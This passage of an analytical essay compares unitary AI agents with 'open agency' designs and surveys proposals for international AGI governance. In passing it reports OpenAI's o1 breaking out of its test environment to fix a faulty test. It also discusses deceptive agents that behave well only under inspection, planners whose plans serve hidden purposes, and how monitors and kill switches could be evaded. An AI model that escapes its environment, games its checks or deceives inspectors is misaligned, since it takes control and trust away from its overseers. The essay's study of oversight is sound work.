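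Both parts have changed considerably. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) said that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and that broader tools would achieve more than specialised AI systems built to use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists the area meant to develop a general-purpose workflow as cancelled. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to mathematical tools. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

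As of mid-2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has two strands of work, according to its programme page. One is building an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and designs. The other applies such methods to real problems, starting with cybersecurity, and its call for proposals was open until 1 July. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

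By then the programme may well have shown that AI can prove important facts about software and control systems. It won't have tested the whole Open Agency Architecture, because nobody in the programme is now trying to put general-purpose AI behind a gatekeeper. ARIA has also set aside the hope of international agreement, which a global institution would need to make every AGI project use a gatekeeper.

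### What inspectors could inspect

Drexler wrote for people who build and use AI, but his design is also attractive for anyone who has to govern it. An inspector can watch, question and test a unitary agent, but if the agent is deceptive, the inspector mostly learns how it behaves during inspections.

An open agency leaves records that an inspector can check. For the battery factory, an inspector could read the chosen plan and the rejected ones, see what each critic objected to and find out who approved the decision. The inspector could also compare the budget with the resources actually used. If a task had permission to use 1,000 hours of computing time and used 9,000, someone would have to explain the difference, and the inspector could ask for that explanation without understanding the model's reasoning.

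The inspector can also test the boundaries between roles, for example by instructing the system that orders steel to alter the plan and checking that it lacks the access to do so. The inspector could also mix 1,000 deliberately bad plans in with the real ones. If the three critics in the earlier example were independent, about one of these plans would get past all of them, and with the shared blind spot about 50 would. The inspector would learn more about the safety of the whole arrangement from these tests than from a certificate for each model.

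Certifying models one by one would miss other dangers too. Drexler expects specialised parts with clear interfaces to be easier to isolate, monitor and constrain, but he warns in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that new combinations of parts can create new risks. A model that only coordinates others could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own. Regulators are used to approving products that stay the same, but an open agency might change its components every week. Inspectors would have to examine the connections between the models and repeat their inspections often.

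Formal proofs could help where the parties distrust one another. Any government could check a proof on its own computers, without having to trust the company or rival state that supplied it. It would still need good reason to think the proof describes the system actually in use, a problem Ammann lists among the programme's open questions. If the proof contained secrets, the parties would also need the kind of structured transparency Bullock proposes.

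All of this depends on the real work going through the recorded process. A company in a hurry could let one agent do everything and have another model write plausible plans and objections afterwards, so inspectors would need access to the computers as well as the files.

The people inspecting an open agency would also need someone to report to. A company's auditors, a national regulator and a global agency could all find the same fault, but the design doesn't give any of them the authority to stop the work, and Drexler doesn't claim that it does. He wants many systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, including the goals of dangerous agents that other people build, and he acknowledges that this may take a degree of human coordination "that is difficult to achieve".

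## The case for a unitary agent

An open agency needs people to read plans and choose among them, which takes time and money. A company could save both by letting one system plan and act by itself. This is a good reason to expect companies to build unitary agents, but it doesn't show that they should, and many people who make the prediction find it alarming.

### The economic argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen criticises limiting AI to "tools" that give answers and leave every action to people. One objection is that waiting for people limits how fast a system can be. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice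 as fast.

Suppose a software project takes 100 days, of which the AI works for 90 and people spend ten reading and approving plans. Dropping the approvals would save only ten days, which is hardly worth the risk. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the project takes 19 days with approvals and 9 without. If it becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days with approvals and 0.9 without, so a company that drops them finishes about twelve times faster. If approvals take a share *r* of the original time and the AI's work becomes *s* times faster, a project that keeps the approvals becomes 1/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*) times faster. This can never exceed 1/*r*, which is ten in this example.

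Humans in the loop may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

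Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from and find out by acting where its predictions fail. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can.

This argument applies only partly to an open agency, which is not a tool in Gwern's sense. Some of its systems act, and they could learn from the results. The speed argument applies mainly to the people who choose the plans. A company in a hurry could remove only those people and keep the separate planners, critics and monitors. The roles would still be divided, but much of the human control would be lost.

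How much time a unitary agent would save depends on the project. Drexler accepts unitary agents for jobs with fast decision cycles, but he calls the gains from merging the roles in a large project "illusory". For a battery factory, he is probably right about speed. If construction takes two years and officials need a week for each of four approvals, removing them saves only about 4% of the time, because the physical work takes just as long. In trading, cyber-attack or AI research, where most of the work happens on computers, the approvals could soon take longer than the rest of the work.

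An open agency spends money on computing plans that it then discards, but this is a smaller expense than qualified reviewers' time. If computing costs keep falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the waste will soon be trivial. Reviewers' time won't get cheaper at anything like that rate.

An open agency might also choose on its own to use a unitary agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a capable planning AI is itself an especially useful resource for whoever controls it, so the best plan may involve letting it act. In Drexler's design, people would see this proposal before anything happened, but they might still approve it, since it could easily be the cheapest plan available.

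Developers are trying to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, says they do this because users want agents and selling them makes business sense. The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. They also expect training for effectiveness to make models more driven, even if nobody intends it. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

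Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. An institution that required human approval would have to resist that pressure for as long as the rule lasted, and the reward for breaking the rule would grow as models got faster.

### How far models can work alone

The longest series of measurements comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers give models tasks, mostly in software, that human experts have also attempted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they turn the results into a "time horizon". For each model, they fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon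 should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

METR (2026) published revised time horizon estimates in January. GPT-4, which came out shortly after Drexler's essay on open agencies, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. METR later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

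The growth in time horizons is better established than any single estimate. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR first put the doubling time at about seven months, and it has been shorter for recent models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so if the measured horizon is ten hours, the true one could be anywhere from a little over four hours to 23. The experts who attempted the harder tasks may also have been more skilled, which might bias the doubling time, and the check couldn't rule this out.

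Equal multiples of task length also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

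A more important limitation is that computers can score most of these tasks automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff scored the tests and considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models can write code for hours but can't tell which projects are worth doing, a company loses a great deal by removing the people who choose them.

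Ordinary work seems to be harder for AI models than the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. On his reading, the length of real-work tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on that trend predicted.

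Anthropic's research is an interesting test, because few companies have better agents or more reason to use them. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, summarises METR's 11-week investigation of it. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from using models as research assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would "play a larger role soon".

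This is a mixed result for both sides. Gwern was right that companies would train models to act, and models can now finish long jobs without step-by-step supervision. In 2023 Drexler observed that people often used AI by asking for options, choosing one and delegating a limited task, and he predicted that this pattern would scale. People at Anthropic still work this way for the most important decisions. But an assistant that takes a four-hour job from a researcher may still be a unitary agent for those four hours, and none of METR's measurements compares a unitary agent with an open agency built from the same models.

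The ability to work on long tasks does not show that a model has goals of its own. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, returns to his contrast between AI and evolved creatures. A model that repairs software for six hours may have no goals once the job ends. Drexler says less about the demand for agents. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says he leaves open what happens if people want agents even when powerful alternatives exist.

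### Would one agent be better?

Few authors defend a unitary agent as the better choice. Gwern predicts agents will win but doesn't recommend them, and Soares thinks nobody knows how to direct an AGI of any design. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares AI agents with animal brains, doesn't name a best design. The case for preferring a unitary agent therefore has to draw on arguments that people have mostly made for other purposes.

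The strongest reason for a unitary agent is defence. If a hostile AI can plan an attack and adapt to resistance in seconds, a committee will be too slow to stop it. In a July 2022 essay on plans for controlling AGI, Soares predicts that undivided systems will rapidly improve and destroy the world before people working with separate AI services can stop them. That prediction is hypothetical, but fast defence is already needed, because autonomous agents have been behind several hacking incidents in 2026.

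Much of that speed is available without a unitary agent. People could approve a defensive plan in advance and let a system carry it out immediately. For example, a water company could allow its monitors to disconnect any machine that sends unauthorised commands to a pump. A unitary agent has a real advantage when an attack is both too fast for people to handle and unlike anything they planned for. But to use that advantage, the owner would have to give the agent broad powers before knowing how it would use them, and a hidden flaw in its goals would do the most damage in that situation.

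A court can't fine a model, so it would have to hold a company or an institution responsible for harm done by either a unitary agent or an open agency. Responsibility might be easier to dispute with an open agency. If its drug killed patients, the company that supplied the planner could blame the critics, and the panel could say that it had relied on both. But a law could easily make one operator liable for everything that its open agency did. The operator's records would also show whether the panel had ignored a warning, and a unitary agent's owner usually couldn't offer such detailed evidence.

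A third reason is that engineers would have only one system to align, and inspectors only one to test. An open agency with ten components has 45 pairs, any of which could interact badly. Even good components can cause harm together, just as a company full of decent people can pollute a river. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a technical form of this problem, in which small changes to a prompt's format or to the way software stores a model's memory can change what the model does. An open agency faces this risk at every handover between components. An agent that learned to manage its own memory and recover from its errors might cope better with surprises.

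The same paper lists the drawbacks of such an agent. Outsiders would have fewer points at which to stop it and would see fewer of its decisions. A single system is easier to inspect only if inspectors can understand it, and nobody can yet reliably determine the goals of a large model. If the inspectors missed a flaw, no separate critic would be there to catch it. For a large project, I expect the lack of a critic to outweigh the trouble of checking 45 connections, though no experiment has settled the question.

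### Soares's dilemma

Soares also has a more basic objection to dividing AI into separate services. He expects either that the services will miss whatever makes intelligence powerful, and so be too weak to matter, or that there will be "enough AGI in one of your siloes" to recreate the whole alignment problem inside that service. He addresses this objection to an imaginary version of Drexler and warns that he has probably misunderstood the real one.

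The planner in a drug project will give the panel poor plans if it can't reason about biology, laboratories, money and the people involved. If it can reason about all of them, it is a very general intelligence, and it could write a plan that looks excellent but serves some other purpose. Taking away its access to the laboratory doesn't help much if people carry out its plans.

When Soares says that limited services are too weak to matter, he means that they couldn't protect the world from a dangerous AGI before somebody builds one. Such services do seem to matter in the ordinary sense, since models that mostly assist researchers have helped to nearly double Anthropic's rate of progress, but faster progress at an AI company might bring a dangerous AGI closer.

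In his later design, Drexler accepts the other possibility. He allows a fully capable model in any role, so his case again depends on whether training can keep a system's goals within its task. People can plan for goals they don't share. A locksmith, for example, can work out how to burgle a house without wanting to rob anyone. Soares doubts that training will reliably produce a planner like that, because he expects a model's abilities to carry over to new situations much more readily than its good behaviour.

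Dalrymple answered the dilemma when he outlined his Open Agency Architecture. He agreed that one part, the one that searches for plans, would contain "enough AGI". That part could be highly capable and untrustworthy, because every plan would still have to pass the formal check.

Dalrymple also conceded part of Soares's complaint that Drexler's approach avoids the central problem instead of solving it. If the central problem is to build an AI that humanity could safely defer to forever, Dalrymple said, his own design does avoid it. He wanted a stopgap because he thought AGI might arrive before anyone solved that problem.

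The reply works only where people can write down what they need. For a request such as "make the country safe from hostile AI", the requirements would have to cover so much of the world that writing them might itself require an AGI, and the dilemma would return at that stage. Dalrymple expected that people would already understand most of the science in his world model, which would reduce the difficulty. His answer is promising but untested at full scale.

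### Whether the distinction is real

Some critics doubt that there is a clear difference between an agent and an agency. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes the typical "single" agent as a trained model combined with tools and ordinary software that stores its memory, limits its permissions and decides when it must stop. Engineers can also give a unitary agent a budget, a deadline and an outside monitor, so these safeguards aren't unique to open agencies. Companies and governments consist of many people but can pursue a goal for decades and resist attempts to change it, and a group of AI systems might do the same.

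Any effective agent needs four things: goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. These can come from different sources. Someone who asks a financial adviser for a plan supplies the goal and the money, while the adviser does the planning. The executor of a will plans and acts to carry out the goals of someone who has died. Most employees are given a goal, plan the details themselves and use their employer's tools.

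On this view, unitary agents and open agencies differ in degree, but the difference is still real. Suppose a user gives a goal to an agent that fixes software, and separate software may stop the agent from deleting files. If the same model interprets the goal, chooses the plan and decides what to try next, and nobody picks from a list of alternatives, the system is closer to a unitary agent, however many tools it has. If another system had to submit three written proposals for a repair and a person had to choose one before anything changed, the arrangement would be closer to an open agency, even if copies of one model did all the work.

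A product can also move along this scale without anyone redesigning it, and a diagram of it might look the same before and after. When developers train a model on long sequences of actions, it can learn to make decisions that the surrounding software used to make, such as when to stop, which tool to use and how to recover from errors. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will keep moving into the model because this improves performance, unless people deliberately prevent it.

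A treaty that required AGI to be an open agency would have to specify who controls each function, because a rule that only required several models would allow a unitary agent with a few assistants. A better rule would require that people can reject a plan before the AI acts on it, and that the model cannot change its own permissions.

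## Other designs for international control of AGI

Someone would have to write and enforce a rule that people must be able to reject an AGI's plans. Bullock would have a global body do both and also control the AGI, but other writers have proposed quite different institutions. Maas and Villalobos sorted proposals for international AI bodies into seven models in 2023, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Some of these bodies would enforce restrictions, while others would only coordinate policy or build scientific consensus.

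The designs differ most in who builds the AGI. An institution that builds AGI can decide directly what the system will be like, but it needs an enormous amount of money and a way to stop rivals. A regulator costs much less, but it can only check what companies and governments let it see. Bostrom would create neither and rely on company law and national governments.

### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design that still involves building AGI. The consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. Companies could still build narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans or detect fraud.

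Many proposals would have auditors examine a system after a company has built it. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a system might gain dangerous abilities during training, so someone has to watch the training and be ready to abort it. They conclude that this requires a single facility with a monopoly. This conclusion doesn't follow, since governments could also station inspectors inside several laboratories during training.

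A better reason for a monopoly is that a laboratory without competitors can stop work without being overtaken. MAGIC would first try to build models that are no more capable than existing ones but provably safe, and would then move slowly to more capable ones. If it couldn't prove that a model was safe, it would stop building until someone found a better method, which a company with a rival six months behind it could hardly promise to do.

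Member states would enforce the ban by making cloud companies refuse any training run above a computing limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations. Runs above a second, lower threshold would need audits and closer monitoring. Members would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to states that stayed outside the treaty or broke it.

A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days at full speed, so even a fairly small data centre could exceed the limit. The limit would also have to fall as AI methods became more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to drop to about 10²¹ after ten years, which one such chip could reach in about 12 days. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a limit on computing may eventually become unworkable.

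The laboratory would be one of the most secure places on Earth. It would keep its systems off the internet, monitor its scientists' private lives and threaten them with prison if they leaked secrets. Singapore is one suggested location, because it has close relations with both the United States and China. Any state could join the treaty and share the benefits, but only vetted researchers would see the most advanced work. The first products would probably be scientific discoveries, which are easy to share because a copy costs almost nothing.

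A drawback of all this secrecy is that many research groups with different ideas would probably make AI safe faster than one would. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, though this would be harder to secure. They also warn that the safety research itself could be dangerous. MAGIC might discover how to get the same abilities from smaller opaque models, which would be easier to control. If that method leaked, someone could use it to make the largest models far more powerful.

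*Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, also gives MAGIC the job of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. MAGIC would then help to police its own monopoly, and would have an interest in treating any competitor as dangerous.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that it doesn't explain why the states with the leading AI companies would agree. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set political feasibility aside. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could each ban large training runs at home and later turn their bans into a treaty. This could happen, but the first country to act would give up its lead before knowing whether the others would follow.

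### What Intelsat was

Forethought looks for an AGI project that the United States might accept. Its model is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built and ran a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's history.

In the early 1960s the United States was losing the space race, but it led the world in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. AT&T, which dominated American telephone services, was already planning one, but it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted a network that would reach those countries and win them over in the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations.

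Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that founded Intelsat. Members invested money, paid to use the satellites and earned a return. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

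Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the network. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first, and the rules guaranteed that it would always keep at least 50.5%. For fourteen types of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it, and the United States still needed some allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

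The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40%, and COMSAT lost its role as manager by 1979. Regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat's founders moved quickly partly because they kept the UN out. The US government expected that the Soviet Union would delay any UN negotiations and that developing countries would demand one vote per state. This is an awkward precedent for Bullock, who wants the UN among his agency's main backers.

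AGI also differs from communications satellites in two important ways. The Soviet Union set up a rival satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. Even a small rival AGI project might be catastrophic if its system escaped control. AGI would also have many more military uses than communications satellites, so the United States would be less willing to share it.

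But the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964. Forethought points out that the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC play roles in the chip industry that nobody else can currently fill. This gives the allies a better chance of meaningful influence, but they may also hold out for better terms, which would slow negotiations.

### Forethought's coalition

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own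 above 10²⁷ operations.

That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The thousand chips that could break MAGIC's limit in 12 days would need about 32 years to reach the higher one, and even 100,000 chips would need almost four months. A violation would be much easier to spot, but members could legally build much more powerful models outside the project.

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that hadn't trained large models without permission or attacked members. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies couldn't vote.

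A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. The partners would share the major decisions, which include:

- which company develops the AGI, and when to deploy it;
- limits on the AGI's goals, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or one person;
- whether to release a model's weights (the numbers that someone would need to run a copy) or hand the commercial rights to a company;
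- who can join, which outside countries are in good standing, and how to enforce or amend the treaty.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If the two-thirds of votes is a share of all equity, the United States needs 14.7% on top of its own 52%, which is almost everything the other founders have. But if only voting shares count, and companies have bought the whole 23%, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Without the founders' rule, it could then pass any major decision by itself.

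The rule that six founders must agree would prevent this, but Forethought's draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The note is a work in progress and, by its own account, probably wrong in many details. This omission should still be corrected, because the project's main purpose is to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence.

The design also includes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. The weights would be encrypted, with parts held in each founding country, so that nobody could unlock them without six founders.

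The note doesn't specify how many leaders would have to agree to use a kill switch. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt the project, and if all nine had to agree, the United States could prevent a shutdown. Bostrom describes a method that avoids both problems, in which data centres keep running only while enough countries regularly send them signed messages. If nine countries could send messages and the data centres needed messages from four, any six countries could stop the project by withholding theirs, but five could not.

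Forethought compares its coalition with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | It limits any one country's power, has more legitimacy and is likelier to share benefits. Pooled resources might give it a larger lead. | More bureaucracy could make it slow or incompetent, and more countries could make secrets harder to keep. |
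| Private companies under regulation | It is likelier to have a monopoly, which would reduce racing and leave time to deal with risks. It may also have better security. | It concentrates power and could reduce innovation. |
| A global project led by the UN | It is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian states and is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. | It has less legitimacy and is less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. |

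The comparison with a UN project is the most relevant to Bullock. The coalition is easier to set up than a UN project, but much of its value comes from having a monopoly on AGI. If China builds its own AGI, the coalition loses the time that the monopoly was supposed to give it.

Forethought tries to attract China by leaving Taiwan out of the founding group and inviting China to join later. Countries that stay outside but stop training frontier models would get cheap access to some of the project's AI, a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the reserved 10%. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9% of the equity. It would give up its own frontier AI for less than a fiftieth of the American share, though it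 could buy more if it joined.

The United States also has to want the project. It would get help with the costs, researchers from allied countries and first claim on the best chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips or to close their markets to American AI. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close.

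The project would also bring AGI closer by paying for larger training runs. Forethought would accept this in exchange for more control, including the ability to pause. That could be a good trade if the coalition holds together. If it broke up just after training its largest model, the world would get AGI sooner without the control that was supposed to justify speeding it up.

### A UN agency that certifies licences

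Most of the other international designs leave AGI development to organizations outside the international body. The Millennium Project, a worldwide network of futures researchers, has studied a UN AGI Agency that would supervise national regulators. A developer would first have to prove to its own government that its AGI was safe. The government would then license the system, and the UN agency would certify that the government's licensing procedure was good enough.

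This modest division of labour has advantages, because the agency wouldn't need to build a model or run a data centre, and governments would keep control of their own companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization works similarly, setting standards that national authorities apply to their own airlines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes the aviation body among the models for a similar proposal, the International AI Organisation.

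The scheme is weak because the most important licences would come from the few governments with the most to gain from a lenient system. The UN agency could refuse to certify them, but it would need a penalty that the United States or China would take seriously. The Millennium Project's questions about certification also cover only non-military AGI, so a government could escape the scheme by moving its most dangerous work to the armed forces.

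The definition of AGI could leave another gap. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) defines an AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems. That sounds a lot like a unitary agent. An open agency in which people choose the plans, and no model can rewrite itself, might not need a licence even if it could do everything a licensed AGI could.

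The same report presents a survey of possible rules and institutions. The Millennium Project based the survey on answers it had already collected from 55 AGI experts to 22 questions, then recruited a broader group of participants, including diplomats, lawyers and futurists. Between 15 November and 31 December 2023, participants could return as often as they liked to read one another's comments and change their answers. This format is called a "real-time Delphi". It is a faster form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see the group's results between rounds.

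Participants rated how effective five global models would be:

| Model | Share who rated it high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, working with a system of narrow AIs | 51% |
| A UN AGI Agency, with some functions managed by other international organisations | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42% |
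| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

The UN AGI Agency came second, but the ranking means little. According to The Millennium Project's web page about the research, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, 335 people assessed the rules and models. According to the report itself, 338 people signed in, but only 229 answered any questions. If all 229 rated both of the top two models, the gap between them was about nine people.

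The participants also weren't a random sample of experts or of the public, because the Millennium Project recruited them through its own network. Almost as many favoured decentralised AGI that nobody owns, which is close to the opposite of a UN agency. The survey shows that a fair number of interested people think a UN agency could be effective, but it doesn't show that experts want one.

When asked what a certification scheme should include, 70% of participants gave 9 or 10 to a way for people and automatic systems to turn off an AGI that breaks the rules. Only 29% gave those scores to software inside every AGI that would let regulators audit it continuously. One participant objected that people who ignore treaties would ignore the software too. The software is still among the report's recommendations to developers and governments.

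### The UN-linked panel and a framework convention

After that research, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese scholar Lan Xue. They took part in a personal capacity, so their support doesn't commit any government.

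Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, lists what the panel wanted the General Assembly to discuss and agree to:

- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments of dangers;
- an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy;
- a framework convention with shared objectives and flexible protocols;
- a feasibility study on a UN AGI agency.

In its final request, which is far from Bullock's proposal, the 2025 panel asked the UN to find out whether an agency could work, partly because it thought managing AGI would be far more complex than managing nuclear technology. But Glenn himself wants an international AGI agency and national licensing within three years, and he urges people to ask their governments for a General Assembly session that would lead to the agency. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Robinson proposed a similar timetable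 in 2025, with immediate talks between the United States and China and an initial UN-convened agency by 2028.

A framework convention would commit governments to less at the start. States agree on general aims and a way of making decisions, then negotiate separate protocols with specific duties. The ozone treaties worked this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few firm obligations, but the Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals two years later. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has proposed a framework convention with protocols for AI.

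This approach has the best chance of getting rival powers to join, since they can sign the treaty before agreeing to any difficult concessions. One protocol might require governments to report large training runs, and a later one might limit those runs. States could add rules as AI changed without renegotiating the whole treaty.

Countries could also sign the convention but refuse every protocol that would require them to give something up. The United States joined the UN's climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions. With AGI, a few years could be too long to wait for the first binding rule.

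### Christoph's treaty organisation

In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, Christoph (2024) proposes one treaty that would set detailed rules and create an organisation to enforce them, instead of waiting for protocols. He wrote the proposal for the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for Bullock's. IAIGO would be a UN body that enforced a moratorium on unauthorised AGI. It would track chips and computing, inspect laboratories, and test systems before deployment.

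The proposal's best feature is its detail, which gives people who think a global regulator is impossible something specific to criticise. Inspectors would visit high-risk sites every three months and other sites every year, and 30% of inspections would be unannounced. Anyone who built AGI without permission would lose access to computing, while a company that reported late would have to submit a plan to improve. Companies could appeal, and a tribunal of nine judges would make the final decision.

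IAIGO would coordinate an international AGI research programme as well as acting as a regulator. Such mixtures are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals that combine functions from bodies as different as CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Combining these roles would let IAIGO offer companies a legal way to continue their work. But IAIGO would then be certifying systems from its own programme, and would have a reason to pass them.

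Several of Christoph's numbers are also implausible. One of his thresholds for AGI development is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the threshold is about 8.6 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of MAGIC's limit. OpenAI used roughly 3,600 petaflop-days to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the threshold would have covered GPT-3, which is not generally considered an AGI.

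Before deployment, a system would have to obey its ethical constraints in more than 99.99% of 10,000 test scenarios. A single failure would bring the score down to exactly 99.99%, so the system would have to pass every scenario. A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would still do so 37% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If people then gave it a million tasks a day, it would break its constraints about 100 times a day. That estimate assumes that the system behaves the same way after deployment as it does in tests.

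The voting rules are meant to satisfy everyone. Countries with advanced AI would get 100 basic votes each, a middle tier 50 and the rest 25, while companies and civil society would share 200. If there were five countries in the top tier, 40 in the middle and 145 in the bottom, the bottom tier would have 57% of the basic votes and the top tier 8%.

Top-tier countries would get extra votes for their technological contributions, and middle-tier countries would get some extra votes for population. The balance of power would therefore depend mostly on these additions. Christoph would also limit any coalition to 40% of the votes, but require two-thirds for critical decisions. Together, these rules would block every critical decision unless "coalition" means only a formal bloc.

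He expects the organisation to take five to seven years to become fully operational. It would rely partly on the UN Security Council to act against states that break the rules, and the United States, China and Russia each have a veto there.

### Shares instead of a new institution

Bostrom thinks new international organisations are likely to arrive too late. In his open global investment model, companies with shareholders around the world would build AGI under government rules. This could begin immediately, because it is close to how the industry already works. The host country, probably the United States, would promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom recommends the model partly as a reason not to nationalise AGI.

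Bostrom thinks shared ownership could also reduce international rivalry. If Chinese investors and officials owned part of an American AGI company, they would benefit from its success and have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Wealthy and powerful shareholders in many countries would also defend the company's property rights. He doesn't expect this to persuade rival powers to give up their own projects today, but it might make those projects less urgent.

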